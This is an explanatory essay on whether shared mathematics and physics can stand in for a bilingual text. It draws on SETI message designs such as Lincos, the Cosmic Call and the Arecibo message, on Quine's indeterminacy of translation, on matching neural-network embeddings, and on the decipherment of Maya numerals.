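# Shared mathematics and physics as a key to alien and artificial minds

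## Whether a shared world can replace a bilingual text

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for signals from civilisations on other planets, and a smaller group of researchers works on what people might send to them. The idea of sending messages is older than radio. Carl Friedrich Gauss is often credited with an 1820 proposal to depict Pythagoras's theorem on the Siberian tundra by marking out a right triangle and three squares, with strips of pine forest ten miles wide for the outlines and rye or wheat inside them. Many later designers have also started from mathematics or physics. Sender and recipient will share no language, but they live in the same universe, and the designers hope this is enough to build a message on.

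Some machine learning researchers have a similar hope. Modern AI systems encode what they have learned as long lists of numbers, which no one wrote and people can't read directly. If different systems trained on the same world encode it in similar ways, it may be possible to match one system's contents to another's, or to human concepts, without a dictionary. In both fields, researchers don't yet know how much of a translation a shared world determines and how much it leaves to guesswork.

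### Bilinguals, cribs and anchors

Jean-François Champollion learned to read Egyptian hieroglyphs in the 1820s with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which carries one message in two Egyptian scripts and in Greek. A bilingual is a text like this that gives the same content in a known and an unknown system.

An invented example shows how a bilingual text works. A stone carries two readable lines, "Oren gave Tal two goats" and "Tal gave Oren two jars", and below them the same two lines in an unknown language, *dupa mek siro lan vo* and *siro mek dupa lan ti*. If the translation is word for word, *vo* must mean "goats" and *ti* "jars", since each occurs only once. *Dupa* and *siro* change places, as the two names do. *Mek* and *lan* stay in place, so they mean "gave" and "two", but the reader can't tell which is which. Nor can the reader tell whether *dupa* is Oren or Tal, because the unknown language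 might put the receiver before the giver. Now suppose a coin is found with Oren's portrait and the word *dupa* under it. Then *dupa* is Oren, *siro* is Tal, and the giver comes first. An anchor is an item like *dupa*, whose counterpart the reader knows and from which further matches follow.

If the readable half of the stone had broken off, the decipherer could still try a crib, meaning something she knows or guesses is in the text. A stone from Oren's grave probably names Oren, so she might pick a word that appears on every stone from that grave and try it as his name.

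Neither method works for a signal from another star. Richard Saint-Gelais, who approaches the problem through semiotics, the study of signs, points out in NASA's *Archaeology Anthropology and Interstellar Communication* (2015) that we would already have to know an extraterrestrial language to make a bilingual text, and that we would not recognise an alien proper name. The numbers inside a neural network also have no accompanying translation.

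Indiana Public Media (2019), in a piece on the archaeologist Paul Wason's lessons from the Rosetta Stone, suggested that mathematics, together with the basic concepts of physics and chemistry, could take the place of Champollion's Greek. Wilson (2004), in *Mathematics for aliens*, borrows an example from Carl Sagan's story *Contact*, in which a message opens with prime numbers, followed by labelled sums such as 2+3=5 TRUE and 2+3=4 FALSE. A recipient who has worked out the numerals can try to work out the signs for plus, equals, true and false. One sum is not enough, since 2×3−1 is also 5 and the plus sign might mean "multiply and subtract one". A second sum, 2+2=4, rules that out.

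SETI researchers have argued heatedly that shared mathematics and physics can replace a bilingual text. In 1994 the anthropologist Ben Finney, who had worked beside NASA's SETI team in the 1980s, told a congress in Jerusalem that alien messages might be very hard to read. As he recalls in the NASA volume, members of the audience lectured him on prime numbers and physical constants. Jean Heidmann, the astronomer chairing the session, added that aliens would not even need to send a primer, because truly intelligent recipients could decipher a transmitted encyclopedia with powerful computer algorithms. One semiotician defended Finney, saying that a totally alien message needs a key.

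### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

The best-known argument on the semiotician's side is about human languages. In *Word and Object*, the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she has to ask questions, so she needs the local words for yes and no. She picks two candidates and repeats people's own remarks back to them; the word she mostly gets in reply is probably yes. She can then ask "Gavagai?" in different situations. If the sights that prompt a yes to "Gavagai" are the ones that would prompt her own yes to "Rabbit", the two sentences have what Quine calls the same stimulus meaning. He regards the claim that they match as an ordinary hypothesis, which may be right or wrong.

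As a word within a sentence, *gavagai* might refer to rabbits, brief stages in the life of a rabbit, rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit, or rabbithood in general. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so the linguist can't point at one without pointing at them all. Pointing to the ear and then the foot and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that doesn't settle the question, because a change in the translation of one expression can make up for a change in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out Quine's argument that the local phrase the linguist takes for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a yes fits rabbit parts equally well.

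The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes a general recipe for such rival dictionaries. The recipe pairs every object x with some other object f(x), so that no two objects have the same partner. Each name that stood for x now stands for f(x), and each predicate P is replaced by one that is true of f(x) exactly when P is true of x. The two changes cancel, so every sentence is true in the same circumstances as before. Quine thought this was a trivial proof that behaviour does not fix what words refer to. He also held a bolder thesis, which he called a conjecture in later life, that two equally good schemes could translate whole sentences in ways that differ widely in meaning.

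Wilson's labelled sums have the same weakness. A reader could take the equals sign to mean "is different from", TRUE to mean false, and FALSE to mean true. The message would then read "2+3 is different from 5: false" and "2+3 is different from 4: true", which is just as correct. No number of further sums of this kind will separate the two readings. Separating them takes an assumption about the sender, for example that the sender means to assert an unlabelled "2+3=5".

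Philosophers still dispute how much follows from Quine's argument. Noam Chomsky objected that every science goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation would stay open even if all the facts of physics were settled. Other critics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, find it absurd that speakers should not know what they themselves mean. For anyone reading an alien message or a network, the modest point that survives this dispute is that the same evidence can fit several schemes at once. *Concept Alignment* treats this as a problem for the idea that taking part in the same conversation means sharing concepts, and the more recent *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) restates it in statistical terms as a failure of identifiability. An answer is identifiable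 when no rival fits the available evidence equally well.

Many rival translations are harmless. A hunter who takes *gavagai* to mean "attached rabbit part" will still catch the same rabbit. The dangerous ones agree on every case so far but differ on the next. These seldom cause lasting trouble among humans because, as Quine explains, the linguist assumes that the local speaker is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. That assumption is in doubt with an alien or a machine, so shared structure would have to rule out such translations instead.

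On Quine's account, some parts of that structure are easier to translate than others. He thought that a linguist could identify "not", "and" and "or" from people's assent and dissent alone. Negation, for instance, turns any short sentence that a speaker accepts into one that he rejects, and vice versa. Theoretical physics is at the other extreme. Quine's example is "Neutrinos lack mass", which is so far from anything one can point to that its translation depends on a whole body of theory. (Physicists have since found that neutrinos do have mass, which does not affect the example.) So a message that starts with logic and arithmetic starts in the right place, but moving from there to physics is harder.

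### What two minds may have in common

Mathematical truths, such as that seventeen is prime, hold everywhere, but the inhabitants of another planet may not have discovered them. One of the specialists interviewed by Gomes (2018) in *From xenolinguistics to cephalopods* remarks that a first-century human would not have understood binary numbers. Whyte, in *Mathematical SETIbacks*, also argues that mathematical concepts have an open texture, which means roughly that past use does not settle how they apply to every new case. Whyte sees this as a difficulty for messages that rely on mathematics to be self-explanatory.

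The usual argument that we would share a physical environment with aliens is that anyone who receives our radio message has built a receiver, and so must know some mathematics, something about electromagnetic waves, and probably something about smelting metal. The specialist who brought up binary numbers also makes this argument in Gomes. It is a good argument that we would share the laws of nature and the technology that depends on them, but it shows much less about everyday surroundings. Gas creatures floating in the atmosphere of a planet like Jupiter would live under the same physics as us, but might have no use for up and down or front and back.

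Minds may also have learned from different data. Two language models trained on largely the same web pages share human idioms, human mistakes and the topics that people like to write about. An alien shares none of these. A chess program that learns only by playing against itself shares the rules of the game with human players but has never seen a human game. Two networks may agree because the world allows few alternatives or because they were trained on the same text, and only the first kind of agreement gives any reason to expect the same of an alien.

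### Recognising, matching and understanding

Success also comes in degrees, the lowest of which is recognising that a signal has structure and did not arise by accident. Saint-Gelais gives the example of a tourist in Turkey who takes the first dotless i for a printing error but, after seeing it repeatedly, concludes that it must be a letter. Counting the different signs in a human script can also show what type of script it is before anyone can read it. A script with 20 to 40 signs is an alphabet, and one with about 100 is a syllabary. Saint-Gelais adds that this rule is based on experience of human writing and need not hold elsewhere.

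Matching means pairing elements of the other system with elements of one's own, as the imaginary stone paired *vo* with goats. It can succeed for one layer of a text, such as its sounds, and fail for another, such as its meaning. Etruscan, a language of central Italy before the rise of Rome, was written in a script similar to early Greek, so scholars can pronounce the words of its more than 10,000 funerary inscriptions. Yet the Maya scholar Michael Coe, whom Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley quote in the NASA volume, says rather severely that nobody has ever translated the language.

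Understanding a text takes more than knowing what each word means. A reader who had matched every word on the stone still could not tell whether Oren and Tal were friends exchanging presents, traders closing a sale or neighbours ending a feud. Saint-Gelais used to draw two triangles on the blackboard, placed base to base, one pointing left and the other right. His students were baffled until he told them to imagine the sign in a lift, where it marks the button that opens the doors. They had seen the shapes clearly but did not know the situation in which people use them. Finney and Bentley raise the same doubt about SETI: even if both sides recognise each other's symbols for numbers and physical constants, they may not be able to go on to biology, culture or history.

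### Networks, representations and embeddings

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. It takes in an input, such as a word or a picture, as numbers, multiplies and adds them in stages, and produces an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training changes the adjustable numbers little by little, over a huge number of examples, until the outputs are good. The numbers that an input produces partway through the calculation are the network's representation of that input. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, a thousand numbers mark a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A representation treated as a point in this way is called an embedding, and similar inputs tend to have embeddings that lie close together.

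Here are three words in two imaginary models that use only two numbers each.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| dog | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| bus | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

In both models, cat and dog are 1 unit apart, cat and bus 4 units, and dog and bus about 4.1. Model B's map is model A's map after a quarter turn. Comparing the coordinates directly would be badly misleading, because the point in model A nearest to model B's cat is bus. Training starts from random numbers and need not favour any orientation of the map, so the individual coordinates of two separately trained models have no common meaning. Unlike these two, real models may have different numbers of dimensions, and their distances agree only in part.

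The distances may offer a way round the problem, because only one pairing of the three points in model A with the three in model B keeps them all the same, and it is the correct one. But if model A's bus were at (−1, 1.5) and model B's at the corresponding place, cat and dog would be equally far from the bus, and swapping them would not change any distance. A rearrangement that leaves every relation unchanged is called a symmetry. When a structure has one, its relations alone are not enough to determine which item is which. This can be resolved with an anchor, a pair of points known to match. Researchers normally get anchors by feeding the same inputs to both models and recording which points belong together. Such paired data are the machine-learning equivalent of a bilingual text.

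The hope in machine learning is to translate between two systems' representations with few or no bilingual texts. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, an empirical version of this hope, is that networks come to represent the world more alike as they become more capable. The broader natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind in the same world will settle on about the same high-level concepts. If either is right, the structures of two systems' representations might be similar enough, and irregular enough, that they can be matched in only one way.

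For concepts that people already have, the need for a bilingual text is less pressing. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* compares engineers who try to work out what a machine designates with Quine's linguist. Unlike the linguist, the engineers can open the network, show it a thousand pictures of cats and a thousand of other things, and look for what differs inside. The labels on the pictures serve as a bilingual text, but people can produce them only for concepts they have. An AI that outperforms people may do so partly because it sorts chess positions or stretches of DNA in a way that no person does. No one can then supply the labelled examples, because collecting them requires the missing concept. The people who want the translation are then the ones who lack the words, whereas in Quine's neutrino example the linguist knows the physics and the local people lack the words for it.

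## Lincos, the Cosmic Call and other messages built up from arithmetic

Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at Utrecht University, designed a language for the easier case, in which the recipient already has the concepts and lacks only the words. He wanted a language in which people could, in principle, send everything they know. He called it Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, and described it in a 1960 book. Freudenthal started from numbers, as the British scientist Lancelot Hogben had before him. According to Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part I* (2026), Hogben sketched a radio code in 1952 with dashes for numbers and flashes for arithmetical operations, and meant to move on to astronomy.

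Freudenthal expected his recipients to know the mathematics but not the language, the reverse of a schoolteacher's pupils, as Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026) points out. The recipients would also have an advantage over codebreakers because, as Freudenthal remarks in *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980), people design military codes to stop strangers from understanding them, whereas he did all he could to help strangers understand his language.

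### The first lessons

Parents can teach the word "rock" by pointing at a rock. Freudenthal could point only to the radio signal itself, so he began with numbers and represented three with three short pulses. This gives a recipient who can count both the sign for three and an example of it. Most other Lincos words are arbitrary patterns of radio signals.

Freudenthal's article begins with a lesson that fails. He sends four pulses, an unknown word that he writes as POF, two pulses, a second unknown word, RIK, and six pulses. Then he sends two pulses, POF, one pulse, RIK and three pulses. POF is supposed to mean "plus" and RIK "equals". But POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", in which case the first line reads "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". Both lines are true on either reading. Freudenthal's remedy is to introduce one unknown word at a time. The table follows the repaired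 lesson as far as the first variable. Its third step comes from the book, by way of the examples in Bassi, in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*

| What the recipient hears | Intended meaning | What the recipient has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pulses, RIK, 4 pulses, and the same with other numbers | 4 = 4 | That the pulses are there to be counted, that the sender is stating truths, and that RIK means "equals" |
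| 4 pulses, POF, 2 pulses, RIK, 6 pulses, and many similar lines | 4 + 2 = 6 | That POF is an operation on the numbers on either side of it, and that the operation is addition |
| 3 pulses, RIK, 11; then 4 pulses, RIK, 100 | 3 and 4 in binary | That two new sounds are digits, whose value depends on their position |
| 3+7=7+3, 3+11=11+3, 3+1=1+3, then 3+A=A+3 | The rule holds for any number | That A stands for any number at all |

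Each of these guesses has alternatives. "4 RIK 4" would also be true if RIK meant "is no greater than". No true equation can rule this reading out, because a number is never greater than its equal. The recipient has to reason that a sender who meant "no greater than" would sooner or later have sent "4 RIK 5". In the book Freudenthal makes this easier by teaching "greater than" and "less than" first. The obvious meaning for a third sign that appears only between equal numbers is then "equals".

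As with the plus sign in Wilson's sums, one or two examples are not enough to settle what POF means. Freudenthal therefore wanted to send a great many. But any finite list of sums also fits some operation more complicated than addition, so the recipient has to prefer the simple rule as well.

The letter a might be the name of one particular number, since 3+20=20+3 is also true. Later lessons rule this out by using the same letter for different numbers. One problem asks for the x such that x+2=7, and another asks for the x such that 2x=5. Since x is 5 in the first and 5/2 in the second, it can't be the name of either number.

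Freudenthal introduces logic in the same way. He places the word for "implies" between pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first. He uses repeating fractions, whose digits never end, to introduce a word for "and so on". He names a set, such as the prime numbers, only after showing some numbers that belong to it and some that don't. Bassi estimates that by the end of the first chapter, the recipient is about as competent as a first-year logic student.

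### Clocks and conversations

The second chapter is about time. Freudenthal sends the unknown word *Dur*, a long dash, the equals sign, the unknown word *Sec* and a numeral, then repeats this with a longer dash and a larger numeral. If the recipient times the dash at 4 of its own units when the numeral is 3, and at 8 when the numeral is 6, a second is four thirds of a unit. The recipient might think the numeral depends on the number of waves in the dash, so Freudenthal repeats the lesson on other wavelengths, where a three-second dash contains a different number of waves but the numeral is still 3. The dash connects the message to the physical world because both sides can measure it.

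Freudenthal then starts a clock that ticks in the background for the rest of the broadcast. He transmits a noise between two moments on the clock, and then a sentence that contains the two times, a copy of the noise and an unknown word, which means "happened".

The third chapter is a sort of radio play. Each speech begins with the speaker's name, the word *Inq* and the listener's name. Freudenthal intends *Inq* to mean "says to", *Ben* "good" and *Mal* "bad". In one scene, a character called Ha asks another, Hb, for the x such that 2x=5. Hb answers 5/2, and Ha replies *Ben*. In another scene, Ha asks for the x such that 4x=10. Hb answers 10/4 and then 1/4, and Ha replies *Mal* each time. Hb then answers 5/2, and Ha replies *Ben*. Freudenthal included 10/4, which is correct but not in lowest terms, to distinguish "bad" from "false", a word the recipient already knows.

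The recipient has much more to guess here than in the arithmetic lessons. Freudenthal states that Ha and Hb are not numbers, but the recipient has to work out that they are speakers, that the first name belongs to the one speaking, and that someone is acting out a scene. From these two scenes alone, *Ben* could equally mean "finished" and *Mal* "go on". Freudenthal provides many more scenes to narrow this down, but a recipient can work out that *Ben* means "good" only if it knows what approval is.

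Freudenthal then uses the same small cast to introduce knowing, perceiving, wanting and promising. One character, Ba, can notice events and make noises but can't speak or count, and Freudenthal uses Ba to introduce the word "animal". In one game, two players take turns choosing a number from one to ten, and whoever takes the total past a hundred wins. Eventually Ha asks Ho to forget something he has overheard. Ho promises to try, but says that the things one wants to forget are the hardest to forget.

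According to Bassi, such a recipient must already share our basic intuitions about arithmetic, which some doubt that every mind would have. It must also interpret a longer pause as a stronger break, and have a language that handles context, presupposition and implication essentially as human languages do. This last requirement is demanding, and nothing in physics guarantees that an alien would meet it.

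The fourth chapter, on space and mass, has a firmer basis. Freudenthal defines the distance between two characters by how long a message takes to travel between them. He can then give a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, from which the recipient can calculate our unit of length. He can also state Newton's law of gravitation, from which the recipient can calculate our unit of mass. He announced a second volume, which would cover matter, the Earth, life and more about behaviour, but never published it. The first volume teaches about two hundred words in several hundred pages, not counting the terms of mathematics and logic.

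### The Cosmic Call, page by page

In 1999 Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, who worked at a Canadian defence research establishment, adapted Freudenthal's method for a message called the Cosmic Call. They sent it from a radio telescope at Evpatoria in Ukraine towards four Sun-like stars, and repeated the experiment with other stars in 2003. Dutil told Hon, in *Lincos with Dr. Yvan Dutil*, that complex things soon become difficult to describe in pure logic, so he and Dumas added diagrams.

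The 1999 message consists of 23 pages, each 127 by 127 dots. Its signs are patterns of 5 by 7 dots, and the designers made any two signs differ in many places so that interference would not easily turn one into the other. *A message to the aliens* (2015) goes through all the pages in order.

| Pages | Subject | What a recipient can check them against |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Numerals, arithmetic, powers, algebra, geometry | The sums and figures themselves |
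| 6–10 | Atoms, elements, mass, length, time, temperature | Its own physics and chemistry |
| 11–13 | The Solar System, the Earth and Moon, days and years | Its own observations of the Sun and planets |
| 14–20 | Terrain, human bodies, DNA, cells, a map of the Earth | Very little |
| 21–23 | The transmitter, the universe, questions to the recipient | The signal, and its own astronomy |

On page 1 of the Cosmic Call, each digit appears as a row of dots, a binary number and a symbol, with equals signs in between. The page ends with the primes from 2 to 89 and 2^3021377 − 1, the largest prime known at the time. By page 5 the message has reached π and Pythagoras's theorem.

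Page 6 is the first page whose content can't be derived from what came before. Dutil and Dumas draw a hydrogen atom as one particle circling another, and state that one has 1,836 times the mass of the other. The recipient has to know from its own physics that a proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and recognise the number here. The ratio is an excellent clue because it is the same in any units. Once the recipient has made the connection, it can work out the signs for "proton", "electron" and "mass", and the drawing helps with "hydrogen". Dutil calls the step into physics the weakest point of the method.

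Page 8 uses hydrogen to define units of length and time. When the electron in a hydrogen atom drops to a lower energy level, the atom gives off light of a fixed wavelength and frequency. Dutil and Dumas list several such pairs, including 656.2852 nanometres and 456.8021 terahertz. A recipient that measures the same red light as 2 of its own units of length can work out that one unit is about 328 nanometres. In each pair, the wavelength times the frequency equals the speed of light, so the recipient can also confirm that it has understood the page.

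Carl DeVito, a mathematician, and Richard Oehrle, a linguist, proposed communicating through chemistry in 1990. They assumed that any society with radio telescopes can count, knows the chemical elements, has watched pure substances melt and boil, and understands how gases behave. A sender can name the elements by number because their order is the same everywhere, with one proton in hydrogen, two in helium and so on. The sender can then use balanced chemical reactions as sentences that a recipient can check. Next, the sender can define the gram by a stated number of carbon atoms, and tie the temperature scale to melting and boiling points and to the behaviour of gases, whose pressure in a closed vessel rises in proportion to their absolute temperature.

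Page 10 of the Cosmic Call, a table of melting and boiling points, uses part of the same idea. Boiling points depend on pressure, though, and the designers calibrate their scale with a chart of water heated at Earth's standard atmospheric pressure, which may mean nothing to the recipient. *A message to the aliens* suggests using the triple point of water instead, the one combination of temperature and pressure at which ice, liquid water and vapour coexist.

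From page 14 on, the recipient has fewer and fewer clues to what the pages mean. Page 15 shows a man and a woman, copied from the plaque on the Pioneer spacecraft of the early 1970s. A recipient that understands the metre can work out how tall they are. But it must recognise a few lines as the outline of a body, and no earlier page teaches it how.

### Pictures in a string of bits

Some designers rely on pictures from the start. Radio can carry a picture as a string of ones and zeros, provided the recipient knows where each row ends. For example, the string 111101101101111 has 15 digits. Because 15 is the product of two primes, 3 and 5, the digits fit only two rectangles, apart from a single line. Five rows of three give 111, 101, 101, 101, 111, a small ring of ones around a hole. Three rows of five give a slanted blob. The recipient tries both and keeps the one that forms a recognizable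 picture. Filling the rows from the other end would give a mirror image, and nothing in the string shows which version the sender intended.

The engineer Bernard Oliver used this scheme in the early 1960s for a test message of 1,271 bits, or 31 times 41. His picture includes two adults and a child. The astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues used 1,679 bits, or 23 times 73, for the message that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent on 16 November 1974. According to *Colloquium* (2026), a history of the telescope, the message showed the telescope, the Solar System, DNA, some biochemicals and a human figure, whose height it gave as 14 wavelengths of the signal, about 1.76 metres. The radio wave thus serves as the ruler, much as Freudenthal's dash served as the clock. Drake's group aimed the message at a star cluster more than 20,000 light years away, and *A Protocol for Messaging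 to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) describes the transmission as more a demonstration of technology than a real attempt to communicate.

Two later designs contain no pictures of people. In October 2017 METI International, an organisation that sends messages to other stars, transmitted a tutorial from Norway towards Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away. The tutorial went from counting and arithmetic through geometry to trigonometry, which it then used to describe radio waves. The recipient would already have an example of these waves, because the tutorial itself was sent by radio.

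Paul Fitzpatrick designed CosmicOS as a message that the recipient runs as a computer program. It needs only four symbols, for zero, one and the opening and closing brackets. In Fitzpatrick's shorthand for human readers, * 3 (+ 1 (+ 2 3)) means add 2 and 3, add 1, and multiply by 3, which gives 18. A recipient who swaps the meanings of + and * gets 9. If the message also states that the answer is 18, the recipient can see the mistake at once. Longer programs, which define new operations in terms of old ones, are even less likely to work if the recipient has guessed wrong. But running a program doesn't show what it represents. A recipient could perfectly run a simulation of one dot circling another and still not know whether it depicted a planet, an electron or a game.

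### Conventions and redundancy

Critics of these messages object that pictures and diagrams depend on human habits. Dutil and Dumas put arrows on the axes of a graph. An article in *Scientific American* objected to the arrow on the Pioneer plaque because arrows come from societies that hunted with them, and finders with another history might not understand the symbol. On page 16 of the Cosmic Call, Dutil and Dumas try to explain hearing and draw sound as a wavy line. Sound in air is a pattern of compression along the direction of travel, so *A message to the aliens* warns that the recipients might think we don't understand it. The hydrogen atom on page 6 has its electron on a circular orbit, a picture that physicists gave up long ago, and Dutil concedes that another culture might draw the atom differently.

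Message designers usually guard against misreading with redundancy. Dutil complains that the Arecibo message is so short, and repeats so little, that readers can't cross-check their deductions. In the Cosmic Call, a recipient puzzled by the drawing of the atom can turn to the mass ratio, and one who is unsure of the sign for powers can compare two versions of Pythagoras's theorem, one written with powers and the other with multiplication. Dutil expects that once recipients understand one part correctly, they will work out the rest fairly quickly.

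The designers' mistakes test this defence. On page 7 they define the kilogram by a number of carbon atoms, but the number is ten times too small. The masses of the proton and the electron in kilograms, given a few lines down, contradict it. A careful recipient would notice the contradiction but might not know which of the two to trust. The same page lists a form of uranium that does not exist, with 208 particles in its nucleus. The designers may have meant lead or bismuth, but the sign appears nowhere else in the message, so the recipient has nothing to compare it with.

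Redundancy helps most when the repeated information comes by a different route, as with the drawing and the ratio. It helps much less when a recipient misreads something the same way throughout, such as taking "equals" for "no greater than", and a recipient who has never seen an arrow will learn little from twenty of them. Redundancy also adds complexity, which *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* warns probably makes a message harder to decode. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024), designed by students, reduces its dependence on human conventions by covering different subjects. Its 5,513 bits contain more mathematics and astronomy than Drake's message, and nothing about human biology.

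Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, argues that mathematics and symbols alone might reveal a language's syntax but little about what its words refer to, and that pictures are needed to connect the two.

### Tests on human readers

In 1962 Drake sent an early version of his picture message to nine colleagues who had attended a conference on extraterrestrial intelligence with him the year before. According to Heller, only Oliver replied, with his own string of ones and zeros that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass when arranged in rows. His reply showed that he knew the message was a picture, but not how much of its content he had understood. About a year later an electronics engineer who had found the puzzle in a magazine for amateur codebreakers sent Drake a correct solution.

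*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes the most detailed test. Michael Busch wrote a message of about 75,000 bits, without repetitions, in a language similar to Lincos. He removed a stretch from the beginning, as if the telescope had tuned in late, and gave the rest to Rachel Reddick. She knew only that it was not a picture like those sent before. Working mostly with pencil and paper, she noticed that two strings of digits were far more common than the others and occurred almost equally often, and she correctly identified them as opening and closing brackets. She then found the signs for "equals" and "not equal", the integers and the operations of arithmetic. Busch had included the statement 870 ≠ 871. If the two signs are opposites, "equals" cannot mean "no greater than", because the statement would then say that 870 is greater than 871.

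Reddick found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest, and Dutil had identified the same step as the weak point of the Cosmic Call. Busch makes the step with pure numbers, including the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, and uses them to define units. After that Reddick moved quickly, partly because she recognised the chemical formulas for hydrogen, oxygen and water and used them to decipher more of the message. In about twelve hours she had read everything up to the description of the Sun and its planets, including a planet with an oxygen-rich atmosphere. Five undergraduates also tried the message for up to an hour each. Three of them found the brackets, and two of these also worked out "equals", "not equal" and the integers.

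Heller tested a message on a much larger audience. On 26 April 2016 he posted 1,902,341 ones and zeros on Twitter and Facebook, presented as a greeting from imaginary aliens 50 light years away. The digits formed seven pages, which showed a frame, a count from 0 to 756, the first 757 primes and four images. One image was of an alien, and numbers above it gave its height and lifetime in units built from the speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant. By the deadline of 3 June he had received 66 correct solutions, about half of them found without help from online discussions. Two of the successful readers were still in junior school. Heller had also asked six questions about the message, and these gave every reader some help. The first asked how tall the aliens are, which told readers that the message contained a height.

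All of these people belonged to the same species as the sender, and most had a similar education. Reddick already knew the Sun's composition and had learned to write H₂O at school. Heller acknowledges that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because it would require two civilisations that had developed their astronomy independently. The tests are good evidence that readers can use arithmetic to work out an unfamiliar notation, but much weaker evidence about a reader who has never seen a chemical formula or a drawing of a body.

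The artist Daniela de Paulis made the task harder in her project "A Sign in Space". In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that she and a small team had written, and radio telescopes on Earth picked it up. Most of the project's partners did not know what it contained. According to ESA, the European Space Agency, an online community of 5,000 people took ten days to extract the message from the raw radio data. The result was an image of white dots on black, which they named the Starmap. Over the following months they turned it into braille, Morse code and origami without working out what it meant.

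De Paulis received the solution on 7 June 2024, more than a year after the transmission, from Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli. Ken Chaffin had treated the Starmap as the starting position of a cellular automaton, a grid in which a simple rule changes the dots step by step. In an account published by the SETI Institute, he explains that the rule rotates any two-by-two block of dots that contains exactly one white dot. After 6,625 steps the 625 white dots form diagrams of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and at the next step the picture dissolves again. He called the notation of the diagrams "universal (hopefully)", though it is the notation used by chemists on Earth.

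The designers confirmed that the amino acids were the intended message, the television station KVIA reported, but the participants had not agreed on what the amino acids were supposed to convey. De Paulis told ESA that she was interested in how a society looks for meaning, not in the solution. She left the interpretation open, so nobody can check whether any reading is right.

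## The Maya calendar and other scripts whose numbers were read first

Scholars can sometimes check a reading of an ancient human script, unlike one of an alien message, because new texts turn up and people may still speak a descendant of the language. Maya writing, from southern Mexico and Central America, is the best-known script whose numbers scholars could read long before its words. The Classic period of the Maya lasted from about AD 250 to 900. Their texts survive on stone monuments, on painted pottery and in three or four folded books of bark paper. One of these books, the Dresden Codex, is full of numbers.

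### Numerals and a friar's list of days

In 1832 Constantine Rafinesque, who had a reproduction of just five pages of the Dresden Codex, announced that a dot stood for one and a bar for five, according to PBS. He had no bilingual text, but the numerals never have more than four dots together, which is a strong hint that a bar replaces five dots.

Later scholars had help from Diego de Landa, a Franciscan friar who arrived in Yucatan in 1546 and had many Maya books burned. In about 1566 he wrote an account of Maya culture in which he drew the signs for the 20 days and 19 months of the calendar, in order and with their Maya names. He added what he took to be an alphabet. His manuscript lay forgotten in archives until 1864. Penn Museum's *Maya Hieroglyphs* calls the manuscript the nearest thing to a Rosetta Stone for Maya writing.

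The Maya used two calendars at once. In one, each day has a number from 1 to 13 and one of 20 names. Both advance daily, so 1 Imix is followed by 2 Ik and then 3 Akbal, and the same combination returns after 13 × 20 = 260 days. The other calendar is a year of 365 days, with 18 months of 20 days and one month of five.

In 1886 Ernst Förstemann, the librarian who kept the codex in Dresden, used Landa's lists to work out how the Maya wrote large numbers. Columns of numerals in the codex stand between pairs of dates. If the bottom numeral counts single days, the next one twenties, the third 360s and the fourth 7,200s, each column gives the exact number of days from one date to the other. This works only if a lens-shaped sign in the columns means zero.

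### A check against Venus

Förstemann's *Commentary on the Maya Manuscript in the Royal Public Library of Dresden* (1906) transcribes five pages about Venus from the codex. The count starts from a day called 1 Ahau, which the scribe leaves out. These are the first four entries, with a full stop between places, so that 11.16 means 11 twenties and 16.

| Interval | In days | Running total | In days | Day reached |
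|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.16 | 236 | 11.16 | 236 | 3 Cib |
| 4.10 | 90 | 16.6 | 326 | 2 Cimi |
| 12.10 | 250 | 1.10.16 | 576 | 5 Cib |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.11.4 | 584 | 13 Kan |

The dates agree with the intervals. Since 236 is 18 × 13 + 2, the day number moves from 1 to 3. Since 236 is also 11 × 20 + 16, the name moves 16 places along Landa's list, from Ahau to Cib.

Even someone who had never heard of Landa could work out from the third running total that the third place must be worth 360, not 400. Adding 12.10 to 16.6 gives 28 twenties and 16. If the third place counted 400s, the scribe would have written this as 1.8.16. He wrote 1.10.16, so he carried after 18 twenties.

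Observations of Venus provide a separate check. Its cycle of appearances lasts 583.92 days on average. Venus is visible before sunrise, disappears behind the Sun, returns as the evening star, and then vanishes for about eight days as it passes between the Earth and the Sun. The Maya total of 584 days and the last interval of 8 days fit this cycle well. The other three intervals, 236, 90 and 250 days, fit badly, because Venus is visible for about 263 days as the morning star, hidden behind the Sun for about 50, and visible for about 263 again as the evening star. Scholars still debate why the Maya chose these three numbers.

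The total is convincing because the rest of the table depends on it. Five periods of 584 days equal eight years of 365 days. After 65 periods, or 37,960 days, the count returns to 1 Ahau. By then the table's predictions are about five days late, because 584 days is slightly too long.

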